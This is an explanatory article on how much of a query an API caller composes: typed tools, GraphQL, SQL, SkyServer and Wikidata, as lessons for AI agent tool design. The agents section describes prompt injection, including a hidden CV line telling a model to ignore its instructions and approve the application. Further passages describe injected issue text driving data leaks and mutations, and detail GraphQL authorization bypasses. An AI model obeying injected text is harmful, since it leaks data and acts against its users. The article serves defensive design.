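# GraphQL, REST and open SQL as precedents for AI agent interfaces

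## Fixed endpoints, query languages and agent tools

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Its designers decide how much of each request the caller may compose. Many publish a list of fixed endpoints, addresses that each perform one operation in a form the provider chose. Most web APIs in the REST (representational state transfer) style work this way. In REST, every resource has its own address, and callers act on it with the standard verbs of the web, such as GET and POST. With a query language, the provider instead publishes a description of the data, and the caller writes a request naming what it wants. SQL, the standard language of relational databases, is the most familiar example. GraphQL, which Facebook published in 2015, does a similar job for web APIs.

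Developers now face the same choice with AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions over several steps. A developer can give an agent a tool that does one thing or a tool that runs whatever query the model writes. Experience with open query languages is therefore evidence about agents, but only to the extent that agents resemble earlier callers.

### One request, made twice

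GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers both a REST API and a GraphQL API. A GitHub issue is a bug report or a task, and a label is a short tag on it. Suppose a program has to show a user the titles and labels of their open issues. To keep the comparison exact, suppose also that these are the only open issues in one repository (a project's store of code), octocat/Hello-World.

In REST, the program sends `GET /issues` with a token that identifies the user. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*, this request by default returns the open issues assigned to the user in every repository the user can see. Each issue includes its labels, so one call is enough. The sample response has 27 top-level fields for a single issue, including full records of its author and assignee and a description of the repository with about forty web addresses. The program needs only two of these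 fields, and developers call the return of unneeded data over-fetching. Because the REST API counts pull requests (proposed changes to the code) as issues, the response may also include them, and the program then has to filter them out.

The GraphQL version, adapted from a worked example in GitHub's *Forming calls with GraphQL*, is longer to write and much shorter to read back:

```
query {
  repository(owner: "octocat", name: "Hello-World") {
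    issues(states: OPEN, first: 20) {
      nodes {
        title
        labels(first: 5) {
          nodes { name }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The answer has the same nested shape as the query: a title for each issue and the names of up to five labels.

REST is usually criticized for over-fetching and for requiring too many calls, though this task happens to avoid the second problem. By GitHub's own comparison of its two APIs, listing ten of a user's followers and ten followers of each takes 11 REST requests or one GraphQL query. GitHub's *Migrating from REST to GraphQL* gives an example closer to daily work, fetching a pull request with its commits, comments and reviews, which takes four REST calls or one GraphQL query.

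The query depends on the schema, the published list of types, fields and operations that a GraphQL service offers. GitHub's schema has an `Issue` type with fields such as `title` and `labels`. A caller who asks for `issues` must specify how many, and the only valid states are `OPEN` and `CLOSED`. The server checks each query against the schema before running it. In one of GitHub's examples, a caller supplies a number where the schema requires text, and the server rejects the request with an error that names the expected type.

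Every field has a resolver, the server function that produces the field's value. *Execution*, part of GraphQL's official guide, describes the order in which resolvers run. In the example above, the server runs the resolver for `repository`, passes the result to the resolver for `issues`, and then runs the resolvers for `title` and `labels` on each issue returned. For twenty issues, the `labels` resolver runs twenty times. The server's work therefore depends on the text of the query, so counting requests is a poor way to measure that work.

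To change data, a GraphQL caller sends a mutation. To create an issue through REST, a caller sends a POST request to the address of that repository's issues. In GraphQL, the caller sends a `createIssue` mutation to the same address as every query, normally with the same POST verb. A security filter that checks only verbs and addresses can tell reads from writes in a well-behaved REST API, but for GraphQL it would have to parse the request body. Even then, the distinction between queries and mutations is a convention, because according to the guide, a resolver behind an ordinary query could technically write data too.

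A caller can ask a GraphQL server for its schema, a feature called introspection. Editors use it to complete field names as a developer types. GraphQL's *Security* notes that operators who serve only their own apps may switch it off in production, but warns that this hides little, because an attacker can infer the schema from the error messages that wrong guesses produce. Introspection also omits information that legitimate callers need. In GitHub's example of adding an emoji reaction to an issue, the mutation needs a `subjectId`, which is the `id` that an earlier query returned. Neither the documentation nor introspection states that connection, so the caller has to infer it from the meaning of the names.

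### FQL and the origin of GraphQL

Before GraphQL, Facebook had the Facebook Query Language (FQL), which imitated SQL. A developer could send `SELECT uid2 FROM friend WHERE uid1=me()` and receive the identifiers of the current user's friends. *Platform Updates* (Elliott, 2013), a post that seems to date from autumn 2011 despite its listed date, announced that developers could now send FQL queries through the newer Graph API and bundle several into one request. O'Reilly's *Retrieving Advanced Data with FQL* recommended the language for selecting only the data needed, for joining data through nested selections, and for saving bandwidth where the Graph API returned too much. FQL had therefore already addressed over-fetching, and Facebook's engineers objected to it for a different reason.

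Facebook's phone apps in 2012 were thin wrappers around its mobile website, slow and prone to crashing. Byron, one of GraphQL's creators, explains in *GraphQL* (2015) that rebuilding them as native apps required the News Feed as data, which the servers had only ever delivered as HTML. The engineers considered REST resources and FQL tables and found both frustrating. An app holds its data as nested objects, while REST offered addresses and FQL tables to join, so programmers had to write a lot of translation code for both the server and the app. GraphQL kept FQL's free choice of fields but replaced the tables with a graph of objects. It also put application code behind every field, so that requests passed through Facebook's existing feed ranking and business logic instead of accessing storage directly.

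Facebook published the first public draft of the specification, *GraphQL* (2015), in July of that year, after outside developers had shown interest in Relay, its framework for building apps on top of the language. By then GraphQL was serving millions of requests per second from nearly 1,000 released versions of Facebook's apps. Facebook's own employees wrote the queries and finished them before the app shipped. A public API such as GitHub's already departs from the setting in which GraphQL had succeeded, because outsiders send queries that nobody at the provider has seen.

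### What Brito and Valente measured

Facebook promised in 2015 that GraphQL would be easy to learn and use. According to Auriemma (2026), in *GraphQLConf 2026 wrap-up*, two Facebook engineers told a 2026 conference that not all such promises had held up once thousands of engineers used GraphQL. *REST vs GraphQL* (Brito and Valente, 2020) tested the claim in a small controlled experiment. After a one-hour introduction, 22 students, 10 undergraduates and 12 graduates, each wrote eight queries against GitHub's APIs, four in REST and four in GraphQL. Two groups of 11 received opposite assignments, so every task had 11 attempts in each technology. Eleven students had used only REST before, four had used both, and seven had used neither. A script checked each answer, and students moved on only when it was correct, so the experiment measured time to a working query.

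The median time was nine minutes with REST and six with GraphQL, a medium-sized difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00055). Students who knew REST but had never used GraphQL were also faster with GraphQL.

The results varied by task. Only one of the eight tasks showed a statistically significant difference on its own. This was a search for ten individual users (not organisations) with more than 10,000 repositories, which took eight minutes in REST and three in GraphQL. Brito and Valente read the logs of five slow REST participants and found that all five had at first left out the qualifier that excludes organisations. The REST server accepted the incomplete request and returned the wrong mixture of accounts. In GraphQL the corresponding argument is mandatory, the editor warned when it was missing, and all 11 students got it right. REST was a minute faster at the median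 for the simplest task, looking up three facts about one named repository, but that difference was not significant.

So the benefit came mostly from declared types and the editor that used them. Brito and Valente credit the schema and add that REST would probably benefit from one too. OpenAPI, a standard for describing REST APIs, already existed, but they thought few providers used it. On that reading, the experiment supports typing more than it supports letting callers compose their own queries. It also covered only cooperative people writing correct queries, and did not examine how much work a query causes on the server or what a hostile caller could do with the same freedom.

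### Agents and their tools

An agent acts through tools. The program that runs the model gives it a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool's name and values for its parameters. The program then makes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model stops. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for this exchange, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. In the specification by Model Context Protocol (2026), a client requests the server's tools and receives a name, description and input schema for each. The specification's example is a tool called `get_weather` with one text parameter, `location`, for a city name or zip code. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits and more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for Claude,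 Anthropic's AI model.

A typed tool, such as `get_weather`, performs one named operation and takes only declared parameters. A developer could also offer a query tool, such as `run_query`, whose single parameter is text containing GraphQL or SQL. Both satisfy the protocol, but the query tool's input schema guarantees only that the argument is text and does not constrain the query it contains.

GraphQL's supporters argue that it suits AI agents. Spalding, in *GraphQL*, a post on the project's blog, holds that a self-describing schema lets an agent discover what is possible and that types help a model reason about inputs and outputs. Byron (2025), in *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification*, presents several additions in the first new edition since 2021 as useful to AI, including written descriptions attached to queries. Brito and Valente's result supports the case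 for GraphQL only in part, because a typed MCP tool already has the declared parameters that the students using REST in their study lacked. A closer test would be a benchmark of how well different models generate valid operations, which a working group planned in November 2025 (GraphQL, 2025). By January 2026, the group was working on ways for agents to understand what a schema's parts are for, as Qu (2026) reports in *GraphQL AI Working Group Recap*. Validity is a modest standard, however, because a valid operation can still delete the wrong record.

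Unlike earlier callers, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in its data and follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In SQL injection, the older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never executes the input. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely preventable. He advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has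 direct access to every tool the agent can use.

Anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public GitHub repository, so an agent that reads issues reads text written by strangers. If the agent's only tool lists open issues, an instruction injected into that text can only make it list open issues, but if it has a GraphQL query tool, the instruction can make it do anything its token permits, including reading private repositories and running mutations.

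### How much the caller composes

Interfaces for agents can be arranged by how much of the request the caller composes when it makes the call.

| Interface | What the caller supplies | What the provider has settled | For the open issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tool | Values for declared parameters | The operation and the form of its result | A repository name |
| Stored query | An identifier and values for variables | The full text of every permitted query | The identifier of the query shown earlier, and a repository name |
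| GraphQL | Any combination of fields and operations in the schema | The schema and the code behind each field | That query, or any other |
| SQL | Any statement | The tables and the rights of the database account | A join of an issues table and a labels table, or a deletion from either |
| Shell | Any command | The machine, its network and its accounts | A script that calls an API, opens the database or erases files |

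Stored queries, which GraphQL developers call trusted documents, differ little from typed tools when called. The difference is that someone wrote them in a query language beforehand. GraphQL and SQL differ more than their similar names suggest. GitHub's *About the GraphQL API* stresses that GraphQL is not a database query language. A GraphQL caller can reach only the fields for which someone wrote a resolver, while a SQL caller works directly on the tables unless the provider adds application code in between. An agent with access to a shell, the command line of a computer, can use all of these interfaces through it.

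An interface's place on this scale does not show how dangerous it is. A typed tool named `delete_database` can do serious damage though it leaves the caller almost nothing to compose, while SQL access to a public archive through a read-only account allows complex queries at little risk. Judging a case also requires knowing who writes the query and when, where the system checks permission, what limits resource use, and whether the effects can be undone.

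Who writes a query determines whether anyone can review it before it runs. Facebook's developers wrote their GraphQL queries before release. An agent with a query tool writes its query during a task, perhaps just after reading text written by a stranger, and may write a different one the next time.

Permissions can be enforced in the tool, in each resolver, in the database, or through the credential's scope, which is the set of operations and resources it permits. A check in the tool does not protect data that the agent can reach by another route. A broad credential makes any gap in the other checks more serious.

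With fixed endpoints, the provider knows roughly how much work each request will take and can control the load mostly by limiting requests per hour. Once callers compose their own queries, the provider also needs time limits, caps on the size of results, or an estimate of the work or data a query demands before it runs. Agents can add to the load by retrying a failed query many times.

An administrator may be able to restore deleted rows from a backup, unless the agent's credential also gave access to the backup. Read-only access is not always safer, because an agent can send a private record it has read to an outsider, and no backup can undo that.

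## Query languages open to the public: SkyServer and Wikidata

Two public services let anyone write their own queries long before developers gave agents query tools. SkyServer has offered SQL access to an astronomical catalogue since 2001, and the Wikidata Query Service has offered SPARQL, a query language for graph data, since 2015. Neither provider knows in advance what queries it will receive. Both receive far more queries from programs than from people, so an agent would not be an entirely new kind of caller. SkyServer's operators report little serious trouble. Wikidata's service has been short of capacity for years and had an outage lasting several days in May 2026.

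### SkyServer's tables and limits

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) photographs the northern sky, and its software turns the images into a catalogue of stars and galaxies. Szalay, Gray and colleagues (2001), in *The SDSS SkyServer*, describe the first public release, which held 80 gigabytes of data on about 14 million objects, with some 400 attributes for each. Most visitors came to look at pictures, but anyone could also send SQL to the tables. A visitor who wanted all the spectral lines of object 512 would write:

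```
select *
from specLine
where specObjID = 512
```

The survey's staff loaded new data in batches, and public queries wrote only temporary results. Each query could return at most 1,000 records and use at most 30 seconds of computing time. Anyone who needed more had to use a private copy of the server.

The obvious alternative to open SQL was a set of search forms, in which users fill in the parameters of a search that a programmer has designed. Szalay (2018), in *From SkyServer to SciServer*, recalls that the director of a national biology database showed the team an article arguing that a programmer who decides what people can search for also limits what they can discover. When the team decided to accept free-form SQL, many people warned that astronomers would never write it and that attackers would constantly flood the server with requests. According to Szalay, astronomers took to SQL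 quickly and there were no major abuses. The team had made learning easier by publishing twenty worked queries, each with the question in plain English, the SQL, and about a page explaining why the query was written that way. Astronomers copied the query closest to what they needed and changed it step by step.

### Five years of traffic

*SkyServer Traffic Report* (Singh, Gray and colleagues, 2006) analysed the service's logs up to mid-2006. It counted 171 million web hits and 20.7 million SQL queries, or 16.1 million excluding the site's routine monitoring. Web traffic doubled every year, while SQL traffic rose to about 10,000 queries a day in 2003 and then stayed near that level.

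Singh and colleagues estimated that analysis programs and bulk downloaders made up 3% of sessions and sent 88% of the SQL, while people made up 51% of sessions and sent 10%. These shares are rough, because they found no reliable way to tell people from programs. The two groups' pauses followed much the same distribution, although the researchers had expected programs to pause at regular intervals and people at irregular ones.

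To measure how varied the queries were, Singh and colleagues replaced every number in a query with a placeholder, which left a template. Sessions that kept repeating a template sent 15.7 million queries from only 12,000 templates, about 1,300 queries for each. One program sent the same counting query 2.4 million times with different pairs of numbers. All the other sessions together sent 417,000 queries but used far more templates. Most of these queries were also simple selections, but some joined 16 tables or combined 85 selections in one statement.

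Programs therefore mostly used open SQL like a typed tool, keeping the operation fixed and changing the parameters. Fixed endpoints could have served much of that traffic. The callers who needed a query language were mainly people, and they sent few queries. An agent can write a new query for every task, as a person does, and send queries as fast as a program. The SkyServer logs contain little evidence about callers who do both.

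Failures were common. Of 10.3 million distinct queries, 9.0 million had correct syntax and 7.4 million returned at least one row. In the sessions that Singh and colleagues classed as human, a third of the queries returned nothing. A syntax error uses little computing time, because the database rejects the query before running it. A query with valid syntax but faulty logic can use much more. O'Mullane, Li and colleagues report in *Batch is back* (2005) that some erroneous queries ran for a long time and never finished.

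Singh and colleagues also tried out a program that took a failed query, searched the logs for successful queries with overlapping wording, and suggested the closest matches to the user. An agent could use such suggestions at least as well as a person. In a company's database, though, the old queries might contain customers' names or other values that the next caller should not see.

### Batch queues and personal databases

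O'Mullane and colleagues built CasJobs, a batch system for SkyServer, to handle what they call "monster queries". Most queries took seconds or minutes, but some took hours, and the database ran them all at the same priority, so one or two could slow the service for everyone. A stricter time limit would have blocked some legitimate research wherever it was set, because the team found that the number of queries fell smoothly as run time increased, with no gap between ordinary queries and excessive ones.

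CasJobs users choose a short or a long queue. Jobs in the short queue start at once and may run for one minute. Jobs in the long queue may run for 500 minutes, but each waits until a server has room. A scheduler then starts the job and cancels it if it exceeds its limit. Long jobs run on separate machines with their own copies of the catalogue, so they cannot delay the short ones.

The result of a long job must go into the user's personal database, called MyDB, which at first could hold 500 megabytes. A clause such as `INTO MyDB.rgal` in the query saves the result as a table of that name. Users can join their tables with the catalogue, write their own functions, and share tables with a group or download them. O'Mullane and colleagues had seen downloads of up to twelve million rows in an hour, much of it intermediate data that users needed only for the next step. Szalay explains that the server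 could produce a few million rows in ten seconds but took minutes to send them over the internet. Writing them to a nearby database instead made the whole system about ten times faster.

By mid-2006, CasJobs had 537 users. The average query ran for about ten minutes and put 250,000 rows into MyDB. Szalay counted more than 8,000 registered users by 2018, and by then SkyServer had answered 364 million free-form SQL queries. SDSS's *DR19 Frequently Asked Questions* still directs users with large, complex queries to CasJobs.

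As the hardware improved, the operators loosened the limits on interactive queries. By the ninth data release, SDSS's *Query Timeouts and Row Limits* also set a maximum of 60 queries a minute to stop crawlers from taking over the server.

| Service | Time limit | Result limit |
|---|---|---|
| SkyServer, 2001 | 30 seconds | 1,000 rows |
| SkyServer, 2005 | 10 minutes | 100,000 rows |
| SkyServer for professional astronomers, 2005 | 1 hour | 500,000 rows |
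| CasJobs long queue, 2005 | 500 minutes | The space in the user's MyDB |
| SkyServer, ninth data release | 10 minutes | 500,000 rows |

CasJobs has only light security. Before running a query, it compares the text with a list of suspicious patterns, such as an attempt to drop a table outside MyDB. The list matters less than it seems to, because the database software already prevents one server from dropping tables on another, as SDSS explains in the CasJobs help pages. O'Mullane and colleagues write that CasJobs "is not security conscious". Astronomical data is usually free to all, and they used passwords more to identify users than to keep anyone out.

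### Wikidata's query service

Wikidata is a public database of facts that volunteers edit, a sister project of Wikipedia. Its query service treats the facts as a graph of triples, each consisting of a subject, a property and a value. A SPARQL query is a set of patterns for triples. The following one, simplified from an example by Verborgh (2013), in *Can I SPARQL your endpoint?*, asks for the names of people born in Ghent:

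```
SELECT ?name WHERE {
  ?city   :name   "Ghent" .
  ?person :bornIn ?city .
  ?person :name   ?name .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. The server has to do a join, finding every combination of city, person and name that satisfies all three lines. How much work this takes depends heavily on small details of the query. Without the first line, the query would match everyone in the database whose place of birth is on record.

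In a conference talk, Malyshev (2018) summed up the service's policy as "No limits (well, almost)". A query had to finish within 60 seconds but could return any number of results, and a client could run several queries at once within a budget of processor time. A user on the forum OnlyCoders quoted the service's documentation, which set that budget at 60 seconds of processing per minute and also limited each client to 30 failing queries per minute. The user had written a loop that sent a separate query for each identifier in a long list, when one query could have covered many, and the server had started refusing the loop's queries.

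Automated callers dominate Wikidata's query service even more than SkyServer. TU Dresden's *Wikidata SPARQL Logs* contain about 575 million requests. About 3.5 million (0.6%) remained after the researchers removed those they attributed to bots.

Unlike SkyServer, Wikidata has no long queue for heavy users. In 2024, a bot developer used Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker of Wikidata's engineers, to ask for a higher limit. A staff member replied that they had no mechanism for exceptions and not enough capacity to serve the bot without throttling it. Another request there proposed a limit of perhaps five minutes for trusted users who had logged in. A stabilisation plan on the same site recommended that heavy users run private copies to relieve the public service. But in January 2026, the operator of one such copy complained there that Wikimedia's request limits were blocking the updates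 needed to keep it current.

The database software is part of the problem. Wikidata runs on Blazegraph, an open-source system that nobody has maintained since Amazon acquired it in 2018. Wikidata's *New Database Backend for WDQS*, a proposal that followed tests up to March 2026, reports about one incident a week serious enough to affect the service's reliability targets. It recommends moving to another system, QLever, which met or beat every performance target when compared with Blazegraph. If QLever handles the same data and much the same queries so much better, open querying alone cannot explain the shortage of capacity.

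To gain time, the engineers split the graph in 2025. Data on scholarly articles, which made up more than half of all triples, went to one endpoint and everything else to another. Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split* explains that a query needing both halves now has to use federation, a SPARQL feature that lets one endpoint send part of a query to another. Users had to rewrite such queries by hand. Engineers kept a third endpoint with the full graph running for those who needed longer, then switched it off on 20 January 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)*, 2025). In *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, Bluerasberry (2026), who works on projects that the split affected, dates the crisis to 2015 and regrets that the community did not discuss it sooner.

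Staff have also had trouble identifying which callers cause an overload. When the service slowed in November 2025, they saw no obvious abuse in their usual tools and turned to the raw query logs. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records that they banned one client, which had a generic name and seemed to send only malformed queries, without knowing whether it was to blame. The following month, the team's work on Wikimedia Phabricator included a task to kill queries automatically after 60 seconds, which suggests that the published limit had not always stopped long queries.

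The outage of May 2026 had a clearer cause. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), aggressive scrapers, programs that collect data in bulk, began hitting the service on 7 May. Blazegraph slowed and many users' queries timed out. The service's throttling then made things worse, because it also refused requests from the internal process that copies new Wikidata edits into the query database. As the copy fell further behind, a safeguard in Wikidata's software began to throttle requests to wikidata.org, so callers who could only read data disrupted the main site.

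Engineers set rate limits the next day, but they had identified the scrapers from a sample of one in 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites, and had missed one scraper. The outage continued through the weekend. On Monday they found the remaining scraper in the query service's own logs and blocked it, and timeouts returned to normal.

### Leaving the joins to the client

Other SPARQL services had struggled before Wikidata launched its own. In *SPARQL Web-Querying Infrastructure*, Buil-Aranda and colleagues (2013) tested 427 public endpoints to see whether applications could depend on them. Some were busy, and DBpedia, which publishes facts drawn from Wikipedia, answered hundreds of thousands of queries a day. Yet few applications had been built on these endpoints. Verborgh wrote in the same year that "nobody seems able to keep a SPARQL endpoint up" and suspected that more processing power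 would not help, because the server did all the work for every client. SkyServer, a partial counterexample, was up 99.83% of the time in its first seven months, although it carried far less traffic than DBpedia and cut queries off after 30 seconds.

Verborgh and others then proposed Triple Pattern Fragments, an interface that accepts only one triple pattern at a time. To find the people born in Ghent, a client first requests everything named "Ghent". For each match, it requests the people born there, and for each person, a name. The client joins the results itself. If 3,000 people were born in Ghent, it may have to send more than 3,000 requests, where a SPARQL client sends one. However, each request takes the server little work, and no client can accidentally send one that takes a lot.

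*Querying Linked Data*, a 2019 comparison of such interfaces, reports that this design improves server availability and throughput. Hartig and Buil-Aranda (2016) note in *brTPF* that it also gives the client more work and substantially increases the number of requests and the amount of data sent. They proposed letting the client attach intermediate results to a request, so that it could ask about a batch of people at once. Aebeloe and Montoya (2020), in *Star Pattern Fragments*, moved a little more work back to the server by letting it answer all the patterns about one subject together, such as a person's birthplace and name. In their tests on synthetic data and DBpedia, this sharply reduced network traffic and was up to 100 times faster than existing interfaces when many clients sent queries at once. Under heavy load, it was therefore best for the server to answer more than single patterns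 but less than full SPARQL queries.

Wikidata offered a fragments interface alongside SPARQL, but in January 2026 its engineers scheduled it for closure the following month.

Much like a client of Triple Pattern Fragments, an agent with only typed tools has to combine results itself, for example when one tool finds cities and another finds the people born in a city. A conventional client does this in code. Unless the agent also writes code, every intermediate result passes through the text the model reads, which is slow and expensive and gives the model many chances to drop a row. Developers can avoid most of this by adding a typed tool for each common join. A service can also offer fixed endpoints alongside a query language. Instructions for agents on browse.sh recommend a fixed Wikidata address for looking up a single item by a known identifier, partly because the response is smaller than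 the one from SPARQL.

### Conditions for an agent inside a company

Both services let the public read data but not change it. A company can limit an agent the same way by giving it a read-only database account, although some read-only tools have had flaws that allowed writes. The agent could also have its own scratch database, as in CasJobs, where it could store intermediate tables but still not change the source data.

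Time limits and quotas should work better inside a company than on the open web, because the company can give every agent its own account, whereas Wikidata's engineers had to identify scrapers from their traffic. ServiceNow's *Usage Limitations* (2026) sets a quota of 500 queries an hour per service account for SQL access to the business data on its platform. If several agents share an account, one that is stuck in a loop can use up the quota for all of them. Because the quota counts a large query the same as a small one, the database still needs a time limit or an estimate of how much work each query will take. Wikidata's separate limit on failing queries would also restrain an agent that keeps retrying.

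A separate copy of the data protects the production database from heavy queries and accidental writes. For SDSS this was simple, because each data release stayed fixed after publication, so a copy could never go out of date. But an agent that answers questions about today's orders needs a copy that follows the original closely. The outage of May 2026 shows that if the original slows down whenever the copy falls behind, queries against the copy can still disrupt the business. A company can avoid this by letting the copy lag and showing the agent how old the copy's data is.

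A company can seldom meet the condition that all the data is public. No query to SkyServer's public tables or to Wikidata can reveal a secret, so neither service had to decide which rows a particular caller may see. CasJobs did hide new releases from the public, but only in bulk, by restricting the queues that led to them. A research group that reused the software for Twitter data limited access to its own members for legal reasons (*A multi-terabyte relational database for geo-tagged social network data*, 2013).

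In a company, a support agent may be allowed to see only one customer's records, while the same tables hold everyone else's. A prompt injection in that customer's message could make the agent query the other records and include them in its reply. Such a query could be short, use little compute, and finish well within every limit that SkyServer or Wikidata has set.

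## Access checks on every field: leaks through GraphQL

A company that adopts GraphQL usually has to decide what each caller may see, because its schema links public data to private orders, messages and account details. With a fixed endpoint, a programmer can check the caller at the start of the request and review the one response the endpoint returns. A GraphQL caller chooses the route to an object and which of its fields to read, so a check at the start of one route does not protect the others.

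### Two routes to one order

Suppose an online shop gives its staff a permission for orders, a permission for customers, or both. A cut-down schema for the shop might look like this, with comments showing where the programmers put their checks:

```
type Query {
  orders: [Order]        # requires the orders permission
  customers: [Customer]  # requires the customers permission
}

type Customer {
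  name: String
  orders: [Order]        # no check
}

type Order {
  date: String
  total: Float
  lines: [String]        # the products bought: private
}
```

An employee who has only the customers permission sends `{ orders { lines } }`, and the server refuses. The employee then sends `{ customers { orders { lines } } }`. The server checks only for the customers permission before it runs the remaining resolvers, so the reply lists what every customer bought.

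Saleor, an open-source system for running online shops, had this flaw. Vulners' *Improper Authorization in saleor/saleor* (2022) reproduces the report, which describes a staff account with only the customers permission. The account could not list orders, but it could read each order's products, vouchers, gift cards and customer notes through customer records. Saleor's own staff pages showed such an account only the number, date, status and total of recent orders, so clicking through them would not have revealed the leak.

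The person who found the flaw suggested restricting fields such as `lines` but leaving the summary visible, because customer-facing staff need it. That requires per-field authorization. Per-object authorization, which allows or denies access to the whole object, would either hide the summary or reveal the products.

A check on the `orders` field of `Customer` would close this one route. But Saleor's orders also link back to their customers, so a caller can go from customer to order and back indefinitely, which creates too many routes to list. The small schema above has only seven fields, and a check on `lines` itself covers every route to it, including any added later. For this reason Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, advises clients to check permission at the nodes of the graph (its objects) and considers checks on the edges (the links between them) ineffective. OWASP's *GraphQL Cheat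 Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, recommends checking both.

### The unguarded `node` field in API Platform

API Platform is a framework for building REST and GraphQL APIs. A programmer who uses it can attach a security rule to a query, for example that only users with a certain role may look up a book. The framework applied the rule to this request:

```
query {
  book(id: "/books/1") { title }
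}
```

It did not apply the rule to this one, which fetches the same title:

```
query {
  node(id: "/books/1") {
    ... on Book { title }
  }
}
```

The `node` field comes from Facebook's Relay framework. It lets a client fetch an object of any type by its identifier, and the line `... on Book` requests the title if the object is a book. API Platform added `node` to schemas by default, so programmers who had guarded `book` also published an unguarded route that they had never written.

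The framework therefore enforced the programmer's access rule on the `book` operation but not on a `Book` object that a caller reached through `node`. According to GitHub's *GraphQL query operations security can be bypassed* (2025), anyone with access to the API could use `node` to read any entity without restriction. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 4.0.22 and 3.4.17. OWASP says that removing `node` from a schema should also close this route, but still advises checking permission on every object.

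HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, had a similar problem in its own GraphQL API. jobert (2019) explains in *Embedded submission form UUIDs can be enumerated through GraphQL node interface* that the website looked up certain forms by a long random identifier that an attacker could not guess. But the database also numbered the forms in sequence, and `node` accepted those numbers. An attacker could request each number in turn, read the form's random identifier from the reply, and use it to obtain details of the security programme behind the form.

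A more serious leak at HackerOne came to light on 31 January 2019, just over a month after the company released a new GraphQL feature. HackerOne had deliberately let anyone look up its users, but according to johnk, in *8 High-Impact Bugs and How HackerOne Customers Avoided a Breach*, callers could also read confidential fields of those users, including email addresses and hashes of backup codes. The leak also exposed some internal notes and the policies of a few private programmes. A check on the user object as a whole would not have helped, because the object was meant to be public. HackerOne's engineers had a temporary fix running two hours after they reproduced the problem. They found no sign of criminal use, and the company paid the finders $20,000. Johnk does not identify the faulty code.

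GitHub (2018) disclosed a flaw in which the server ran its permission checks, but other parts of the same query could change their results. GitHub lets an organisation restrict which outside applications may use its data. While running a query, the server stored the current repository in a variable that the permission checks used, and it did not always clear the variable between checks. If a query fetched a public repository at the end, later checks could use that repository and skip the organisation's restrictions, because anyone may read a public repository. GitHub fixed this by resetting the stored state before and after every permission check. A fixed endpoint that loads one repository per request gives an attacker less opportunity to mix two permission decisions.

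### Gateway, resolver, business logic or database

A gateway, the server that receives requests before the API does, can reject callers who have not logged in and can block whole operations. But it has only the query text, so it cannot tell whose order `order(id: 512)` requests. Some companies use a GraphQL server as a gateway to older REST services and leave all permission checks to those services. Bishop Fox warns that this arrangement fails if the GraphQL server also caches responses. The server may then answer an unauthorized caller from the cache, without contacting the service that would have refused the request.

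A resolver receives the caller, the object and the field, so it can make a precise access decision. But a schema may have thousands of resolvers, and a programmer can forget the check in any of them. Many GraphQL libraries also supply a default resolver that just returns the stored value. Bishop Fox says access flaws are especially common in GraphQL because developers overuse these defaults and there is no central layer for permissions.

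Rules in the resolvers also protect only GraphQL. The REST API of Foreman, a tool for managing servers, limited users to their own locations and organisations. Foreman's GraphQL resolvers lacked those limits, so users could see location and organisational data they were not authorized to see, as *Bug #38913* records. The fix was to make both interfaces use the same authorization logic.

Such shared rules naturally belong in the business logic, the application code that every interface calls. HackerOne built a layer of this kind between GraphQL and its database, as siebejan describes in *The $30,000 Gem*. Before returning a vulnerability report, the layer determines the caller's relationship to it and applies a rule to each attribute. Participants can always see the title, and everyone else can see it once the report is public. Outsiders can read the vulnerability itself only after full disclosure.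 Only team members can see who is handling the report. If a caller requests a forbidden attribute, the layer returns an empty value.

Such a layer makes rules easy to find and review, but the rules can still be wrong or missing. In 2020 HackerOne disclosed that people who had not logged in could read information about certain checklists, even though the layer contained a rule for them (jobert, 2020, *Unauthenticated users can obtain information about Checklist objects with unclaimed ChecklistCheck objects*). A missing rule caused another leak, which let an attacker see users' hidden email addresses through project invitations. HackerOne paid $8,500 to the person who found it (Graham Cluley, *HackerOne rewards bughunter who found critical security hole in… HackerOne*).

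A layer above the database can also leak hidden data through sorting and filtering. Siebejan gives the example of a caller who cannot read a report's title but can sort a list by title. If the hidden report appears between titles beginning with C and titles beginning with E, its own title probably begins with D, and with enough time the caller could work out the rest. The leak occurs because the database does the sorting but does not contain the application's rules. Totals and counts can leak in the same way. Reigertje (2023), in *Private information exposed through GraphQL search endpoints aggregates*, reported that summary figures in HackerOne's search could reveal the names of private programmes.

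Row-level security puts access rules in the database, so it can remove forbidden rows before any sorting or counting. It helps less with HackerOne's harder problem of reports that a caller may see only in part, because a rule about rows does not hide one column of a visible row. The cases above support keeping object and field rules in shared business logic, with database rules as a second barrier where whole rows are private.

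### Bessey's criticism and Giroux's reply

All these checks take time. In *Why, after 6 years, I'm over GraphQL* (May 2024), the developer Matt Bessey called authorization the biggest source of performance problems in his experience and wrote that queries were regularly "spending more time authorising data than anything else". The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) had seen many of Bessey's other complaints before, such as the difficulty of stopping deeply nested queries, but had not considered how much authorization could slow queries down.

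Suppose a query fetches 50 orders with four protected fields each. The server has to make 200 access decisions, and if each one looks up the caller's relationship to the order, it sends 200 small requests to the database to protect data that it may have fetched in one. If the server determines the caller's role once per order, as HackerOne's layer does for reports, it needs 50 lookups. If it fetches the roles for all the orders together, it needs one. But programmers have to build this for every combination of fields that a caller might choose. A programmer writing a fixed endpoint knows which data the response will contain and can often load the data and the permissions together.

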